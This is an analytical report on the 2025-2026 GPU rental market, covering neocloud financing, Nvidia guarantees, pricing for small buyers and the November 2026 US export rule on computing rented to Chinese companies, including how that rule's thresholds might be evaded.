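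The leading AI developers took much of the future supply through contracts of four or five years. These typically covered 50 or 100 megawatts, which is about 24,000 or 48,000 GB300s. Even the smaller size is enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days. Neoclouds like such deals because one sale fills a whole data center and banks will lend against the contract.

Smaller customers had such trouble because of what banks preferred to finance. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) found that before lenders would finance a cluster, they wanted a five-year contract with a large, creditworthy company, or a guarantee from one. CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on part of a loan that Meta backed, but about 10% on debt without such support. A neocloud that wanted to rent to many small customers for a few months each would have had to borrow at the higher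 rate, if it could borrow at all. So a start-up with plenty of cash could fail to get chips because it had no credit rating that a bank would accept.

Nvidia still didn't want to depend on a few giant buyers, so it began guaranteeing neoclouds' income. Under its program, which typically lasts six years, it promises to rent a neocloud's GPUs at an agreed minimum price if nobody else will. In return, it takes a share of any rent above that minimum. In one example, a customer pays $6.75 an hour for a GB300 and the guaranteed minimum is $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52.

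Nvidia wants these neoclouds to offer shorter contracts to more kinds of customers. Nvidia's guarantee gives lenders less reason to care who rents the GPUs, so the program could weaken one of the credit checks that large customers face. By December 2026 Nvidia had promised cloud companies up to $118 billion in guarantees, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

By September there were far more GPU providers, but they had little to rent. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) tracked 323 providers, up from 124 in SemiAnalysis' first survey, and declared that "GPU supply has gone to zero." This was an exaggeration, since customers were still completing rentals, but it describes what a new customer would have found. Nebius could charge new AI laboratories "seller's prices."

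### The hyperscalers' own products

Hyperscalers also had to choose between their cloud customers and their own products. On an earnings call in January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company allocated GPUs first to products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to its own research, and gave Azure's customers the remainder. Azure grew by 39%, and she said it would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs installed in the previous two quarters.

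Azure also limited new customers by location. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Microsoft was restricting new subscriptions in Northern Virginia and Texas, two of its main data-center hubs, until at least the first half of 2026. The shortage there involved ordinary servers as well as GPUs. This kind of restriction favors existing customers even when a new customer's plans are harmless, much as Microsoft's moderator had described in January 2025.

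Amazon's own AI chips did little to ease the shortage. The company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April 2026 that Trainium2 was nearly sold out and that customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4, which was due the following year.

Even the leading AI developers ran short of computing power. Anthropic started metering use at peak hours, and OpenAI dropped its video generator Sora partly to free computing power for other products, according to a Wall Street Journal story reposted by Low (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she spent a lot of time looking for last-minute computing power. *Silicon ceiling* (2026) reports that Anthropic's service was down for about 30 minutes a day in April. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by October executives were stepping in personally to get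 computing power and bitter rivals were forming alliances.

This made the market harder for smaller buyers. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic had signed fewer big deals than OpenAI early on, and now had to use lower-quality providers it would previously have avoided. A start-up would try those same providers after the hyperscalers turned it away, and few start-ups could outbid Anthropic.

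### The price of being small

Anthropic also rented from SpaceX, which has an AI unit and very large data centers around Memphis. Until November 2026, SpaceX charged about $15 to $15.50 per GPU-hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid roughly $10 to $12, so small customers paid 25% to 55% more for the same generation of chip.

A 10²⁵ FLOP training run would take about 1,430 B200s for 90 days, by the CSIS conversion. It would cost about $47 million at SpaceX's small-cluster price and $34 million at the middle of the large customers' range. A group that only wanted to train a model could have done the same run on H100s for about $21 million at late-November prices. SemiAnalysis also found that H100s could be the best value for training, which is one reason they stayed scarce.

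Customers also paid more for short contracts. In July, Nishball and colleagues put the price of a GB300 at about $4 an hour on a six-year contract, but used $6.75 an hour in their example of a one-year rental. They knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year terms, and some of these wanted up to 100% of the money in advance, which could pay for the entire cluster.

At the end of 2024, a customer renting 1,024 H100s for a year could expect to pay about $4.5 million upfront. With full prepayment at the March 2026 price, the same contract required $21.1 million at signing. That would exclude many start-ups, but not a rich company hiding its owner. Such a company could do a 10²⁵ FLOP training run on about 800 H100s for $16.5 million if it could wait a year for the model.

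### What start-ups and researchers went without

Start-ups with venture capital usually want a large cluster for a short time, to produce results and raise more money. Nishball and colleagues found that these companies instead had to accept longer contracts or larger prepayments than they wanted. Many rented fewer GPUs than they needed, used a different type, or agreed to a start date far in the future.

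Inference providers, which run finished models for other companies, couldn't predict demand, so they refused to sign contracts longer than a year, even if that meant going without capacity. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that some of them responded to the shortage by buying hardware. Owning hardware also takes them outside the cloud providers' quotas and checks.

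Less is known about university researchers, but the terms on offer suited them badly. A research grant is usually a fixed sum, so a higher price means less computing. A group with $50,000 could rent 64 B200s for about five days at Ornn's early-September price of $6.38 per GPU-hour, but for less than four days at the December price. It could hardly sign a five-year contract or prepay the $1.3 million that 64 H100s would cost for a year at $2.35 per GPU-hour.

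As customers had in 2023, some start-ups reserved more GPU capacity than they could use because they feared missing out. Brokers told The Information that AI developers were quietly renting out servers they didn't need between training runs (Faisal 2026, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*). One of these developers was a well-known company earning tens of millions of dollars a month.

### The price cuts of November 2026

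In late November, SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters to $10 to $12 an hour, about what its large customers were paying. SemiAnalysis told clients it was starting to see a broader cooldown. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the extra that smaller customers had paid a "scarcity premium" and concludes that it is gone. That is true of SpaceX's list price, but one provider's price cut doesn't show that it is true of the whole market.

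SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX has been offering them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below Ornn's price at the time. At that price, the cluster would bring in about $183 million a month. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX has delivered everything in the contract, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). The cluster is therefore a small and aging part of what Anthropic rents, so not renewing the lease is weak evidence that Anthropic needs less computing.

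The two companies disagree about whether the arrangement will continue. An Anthropic executive told analysts in November that it would not extend past mid-2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably rent much more. After early 2027, Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice.

Rents on long contracts reportedly fell further. Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips dropped by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a report by The Information summarized in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Cheah, who had written about the surplus of 2024, said his new three- to five-year contracts for B200s and B300s were 20% cheaper than the October average. His figure is more reliable because it comes from contracts he signed.

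The report attributes the fall in prices to new US export controls, which had freed chips intended for Chinese customers, and to higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers, which had reduced demand for hardware. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and a customer who expects that increase has little reason to sign a five-year contract at 2026 prices.

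Short-term rents fell less. In late November, Ornn's B200 price was 8.8% below its peak earlier in the month, its H200 price was down 16%, and its B300 price was 24% below its mid-October peak, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). By early December the B200 price had slipped a little further, to $8.92, still 40% higher than three months before. Rents for H100s, H200s and B200s rose in the week to November 28, according to *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

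A surplus of chips can also exist alongside a shortage of capacity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, but a server can't be rented out until a data center has the power to run it.

### Large clusters and the comparison with 2024

Musk confirmed SpaceX's price cut but said its average rent per GPU was still rising. He said prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, some of them significantly (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). SpaceX rents out such clusters, so he has an interest in saying this. The average could also rise simply because SpaceX is renting out more of its expensive chips.

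In December, Gavin Baker, an investor who backed Nvidia early, similarly said that companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs couldn't find enough, even when they offered more than November's prices. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), which reports his claim, adds that the lower prices for smaller clusters apply to those that don't need high-speed networking. Baker may want Nvidia to do well, but his claim fits the prices of 2024, when large clusters with fast networks also stayed expensive.

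For training, the network matters more than the 5,000-GPU limit. By the CSIS conversion, 5,000 B200s could do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so a deployment Musk would call "small" could train a serious model if it had fast links. So far, the price cuts seem to have helped customers who run finished models or many separate experiments more than those planning a large training run.

In 2024, the surplus mostly helped customers who couldn't commit, because on-demand and short-term prices fell furthest. The largest reported price drops of 2026 help customers who can sign for years, because they have been in multi-year contracts. H100s cost $2.95 an hour on November 28, almost 50% more than the $2 blocks Cheah found in 2024.

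Companies are again reselling unused reservations, which is how strangers got hundreds of GPUs for a week in 2024. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes startups trying to resell quietly through brokers, so a newcomer would have to find a broker first. There is no sign yet that neoclouds have gone back to 25% deposits or that hyperscalers have raised default quotas for new accounts. Lower prices may take months to change such terms; the 2024 surplus built up over more than a year.

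The 50,000 H200s have no equivalent in 2024, when the leftover clusters were mostly small. Together, they could do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, for $540 million at SpaceX's asking price. SpaceX could rent them all to another leading developer or divide them among dozens of smaller customers. In the second case, a start-up could get a few thousand GPUs in a data center built for frontier training, but it is too early to know what minimum term or deposit SpaceX would ask for.

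## November 2026: a legal limit on computing rented to Chinese companies

The Chinese rentals in Indonesia and Malaysia were lawful because US export rules didn't cover remote use. After trying several other approaches, the government extended the controls to large rentals with a new rule on November 19, 2026. The rule applies only to companies from certain countries.

### Earlier attempts in Washington

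The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, began by proposing identity checks in January 2024. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was based on an executive order of January 2021, but the reporting duty came from a 2023 order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The bureau doesn't appear to have put either requirement into force.

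The bureau next tried limiting countries instead of checking customers. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, puts the rule's exception for small purchases at 26.9 million TPP per calendar year for each "ultimate consignee", or 1,699 H100s at about 15,832 TPP each. The consignee was the owner of the chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

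The count reset every January, so a buyer could have ordered 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 a few weeks later. Together, the chips could have done a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 90 days. The exception counted only chips a company owned, so a customer could also have rented from several small owners without using any of its own allowance.

The chip industry's American trade association, SIA (2025), opposed the rule for other reasons, objecting to a "country-by-country quota system" that covered mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". On May 13, 2025 the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), the bureau left the text in the regulations but didn't enforce it, while older license requirements for exports to Chinese companies stayed in place. The rule of November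 2026 formally removed most of that text.

In January 2026 the bureau set conditions for selling some chips to China itself, up to a TPP limit of 21,000, which includes the H200. The conditions (Federal Register, 2026) capped a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what its maker shipped to customers in the United States. They also required the buyer to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, a duty that a cloud company in Malaysia did not have at the time.

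The Remote Access Security Act, which the New York Republican Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would address the same gap by extending export controls to remote access. By mid-November 2026 it had passed the House but had not become law, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). Senators have proposed other measures, including congressional review of licenses to sell advanced chips to China and a system for tracking chips after their sale.

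### Who needs a license

Lawler's bill would settle the long-standing legal question of whether the bureau's rules cover cloud computing. In 2009 and again in 2014, the bureau said that providing computing over the cloud was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position but does not abandon it, because it regulates the chips rather than the rental service.

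Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export advanced AI chips, move them between foreign countries or transfer them within one if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies from certain countries. The first to need a license is therefore the seller of the chips, not the customer who rents them.

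According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026) counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Whether the limit applies depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese, but a Singapore start-up with Chinese founders might not, if its headquarters really is in Singapore. Sellers and data centers must also investigate whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer, so they should at least ask about Chinese investors.

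Sellers can't avoid the rule by deliberately not asking questions, because US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. A data center that buys chips for permitted customers and later rents them to Chinese companies also needs a license if it exceeds the threshold, because the regulations treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer.

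Suppose a Japanese cloud company buys 1,000 B200s and rents 300 of them to a Chinese company. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the Chinese customer gets 10.8 million TPP, and the cloud company doesn't need a license. Then a second Chinese company asks to rent 50. The total would rise to 12.6 million, and the cloud company would need a license before accepting, although neither customer is large. This assumes that the bureau adds together the computing rented to all such customers, which seems the natural reading of a threshold for a whole data center. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how the bureau calculates the total.

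The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A provider therefore can't stay below it by putting half of a Chinese customer's chips in a second building on the same network. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

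The bureau will decide on providers' license applications case by case. It has exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, because it thinks they don't pose the same threat. This exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, but a customer can use the same GPUs to recommend videos one month and train a language model the next, and the provider may know only what the customer tells it.

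Data centers that were already providing significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. They must have the license by that date, not just have applied, so whether they meet the deadline depends partly on how fast the bureau processes applications. If they continue providing the computing after that without a license, they "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

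The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian neocloud now needs a license for its GPUs even if all its customers are Malaysian, while AWS can expand its data centers there without one. Customers in those countries may therefore depend more on American hyperscalers, whose default GPU quotas are zero.

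### What 12 million TPP can train

In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

The table gives the equivalent for other chips and the most training they could do, with the usual 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips at the threshold | Computation in 90 days | Computation in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
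| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The B300 allows less training because its high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic it is only about as fast as a B200. A Chinese developer that wants to train as much as possible without a license therefore has reason to avoid the B300, the newest chip, unless it can train in 4-bit arithmetic.

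The threshold is less than a quarter of the 3,250 H100s needed for a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 90 days. Like a quota, it doesn't limit how long a customer uses the chips. With 758 H100s, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take 386 days and a 10²⁶ FLOP run more than ten years. The rule makes frontier-scale training on rented chips impractical for a Chinese company that uses one unlicensed provider.

The known rentals were far larger than the threshold. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta is about seven times as large, and the one ByteDance planned in Malaysia is 108 times as large.

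The limit still allows much useful work. A Chinese start-up could rent a cluster of 512 H200s, like the one used to train INTELLECT-3, without anyone needing a license, as long as the data center was abroad and had few other Chinese customers. Fine-tuning that took 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of a 10²⁶ run, would need 39 days on 758 H100s. Renting 758 H100s for 90 days costs about $4.5 million at the October 2026 neocloud price.

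A company could also divide a larger run among several providers. Renting just under 758 H100s from each of five unconnected providers would give it enough computing for 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Each provider would see only a fifth of the order and think it was below the threshold. It's unclear whether the data centers would count as "linked" if only the customer connected them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 43 such data centers, which is probably impractical even with the newer methods for training over slow connections.

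Chinese companies may be able to get around the limit more easily by renting chips in the United States. The license requirement covers chips exported or transferred abroad, and the bureau says it is targeting overseas data centers. An American cloud company that installs chips in Virginia doesn't export them, so this rule doesn't appear to stop it from renting them to a Chinese company.

### Nvidia's own limits on Chinese customers

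Nvidia had started to limit Chinese rentals before the government did. It was telling its data-center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. The Financial Times heard this from five people familiar with the matter, according to *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (InternetUA, 2026). They said Nvidia gave the instruction orally over several months and not in formal documents. Its sales and regional teams monitored compliance. The condition applied worldwide, but only to future contracts.

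*Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (Radar Digital, 2026) points out that it is uncertain how binding this condition was. In the reply that InternetUA summarizes, Nvidia argued that US policy had long encouraged cloud companies to build on American technology and attract customers everywhere, but it didn't address the 51% figure. Some cloud operators took the condition seriously enough to complain. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the objection that it "will definitely hurt business".

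A percentage cap limits a provider's dependence on Chinese customers but hardly limits what those customers can train. If Nvidia measured it by the number of GPUs, a provider with 36,000 B200s could rent 17,640 of them to ByteDance, enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The November rule allows 333 B200s without a license. The condition would have been harder on a company like Aolani, which planned its whole expansion around ByteDance and would have had to find other customers for more than 18,000 GPUs.

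After the rule took effect, the private limits became stricter than the law. Stan (2026), citing CNBC, reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds they wouldn't supply GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. The law allows up to 758 H100s, but a seller who allows that many must trust the neocloud to stay below the threshold for years. A complete ban is simpler to enforce, and the seller loses few sales while other buyers are waiting. If many sellers do the same, a Chinese biology start-up that wants 16 GPUs may find no neocloud willing to rent them, although the rule was never meant to stop it.

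Nvidia has also cut off an entire company, Megaspeed, which it put on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that ABC News carried. Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, so Nvidia acted only after the government had shown an interest, and by then Megaspeed already had its chips.

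### How the rule differs from a quota

Cloud quotas, Nvidia's condition and the November rule all limit how many GPUs some customers can rent, but for different reasons and with different consequences.

| | Cloud provider's quota | Nvidia's 51% condition | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A request for more GPUs than the account's limit | New rentals that would give Chinese customers more than 49% of a provider's business | More than 12 million TPP for companies from the listed countries |
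| Customers affected | Mostly new or little-known ones, from any country | Chinese companies | Companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another listed country |
| In a surplus | The provider can relax it | Nvidia can relax it | Stays in force until the government changes it |
| Who checks | The provider's software and staff | Nvidia's sales and regional teams | Chip sellers and data centers, under the bureau's supervision |
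| After a breach | Suspension of the account | No published penalty; perhaps fewer chips | Fines or prison for serious violations, and loss of future chips |

A quota doesn't depend on who owns the customer, but the rule requires sellers and data centers to find out, which the commercial reviews of 2023 and 2024 rarely did. In the earlier example, a company with a hidden owner rents 3,250 H100s and pays in advance. If it rents them outside the United States and its owner is a Chinese company, the provider now has a legal reason to trace the ownership and could lose its supply of chips if it doesn't. But a provider that establishes only that the owner isn't from a listed country has complied with the rule.

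The difference between a provider's own limits and a legal one matters most when GPUs are plentiful. At the neocloud price of October 2026, a provider with 758 idle H100s gives up about $50,000 a day, so it has a strong reason to relax its own limits. It has the same reason to rent to a Chinese customer, but doing so would now risk prosecution and the loss of its next shipment from Nvidia. A surplus could still weaken the legal limit indirectly, because providers with idle GPUs would have more reason to accept a customer's account of its ownership without checking it.

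Legal limits can be temporary too, and the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after four months. Quotas depend on the market for GPUs, but the new rule depends on relations between the US and China and could become a bargaining chip in trade talks. Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, on the day the bureau announced the rule. He also suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

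The rule may make it easier for other newcomers to get chips. If sellers and neoclouds drop their Chinese customers, others can rent those GPUs. Reports have linked the fall in prices in late November partly to the new controls.

### Criticism and replies

The bureau issued the rule without giving the public advance notice or a chance to comment. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department justified it with its powers under a 2018 export control law. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign more rental contracts. But the companies that must comply had no chance to point out unclear terms, such as "linked data centers", before the rule took effect.

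Staff at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's name for AI. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau's staff will have to interpret and enforce a text that others drafted. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said a few days earlier that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

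The law firm Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies significant but contestable. The bureau's positions of 2009 and 2014 gave providers good reason to think those rentals were lawful. If the bureau now treats some of them as violations, providers that identified their customers openly would be the easiest to punish, because they have the records.

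Nvidia's defense of its cloud partners suggests the commercial objection that Chinese developers who can't rent American chips will turn to suppliers outside American control. The bureau replies that the same computing can train models that help develop weapons, spy on networks or spread disinformation. The case-by-case reviews and the exemption for recommender systems are meant to spare ordinary business, but the sellers' complete ban also affects customers far below the threshold, which makes the bureau's reply less convincing.

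Others in Washington want stricter controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and the Senate's bills go further. Whether the rule is strict enough depends on which models the government is worried about. The rule makes a 10²⁶ FLOP training run very difficult without a license, but companies could still fine-tune a strong open model, which may be enough for some military uses.

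All of these disputes concern China and the other listed countries. The rule doesn't address customers from anywhere else, however little a provider knows about them. The January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify customers from every foreign country, but it would not have covered American customers or foreign providers. Under the November rule, a company registered in Switzerland last month could rent 32,500 H100s there without anyone needing a license, provided that neither its headquarters nor its parent was in a listed country. Its provider would have to rule out Chinese ownership but would not have to ask what the company planned to train.
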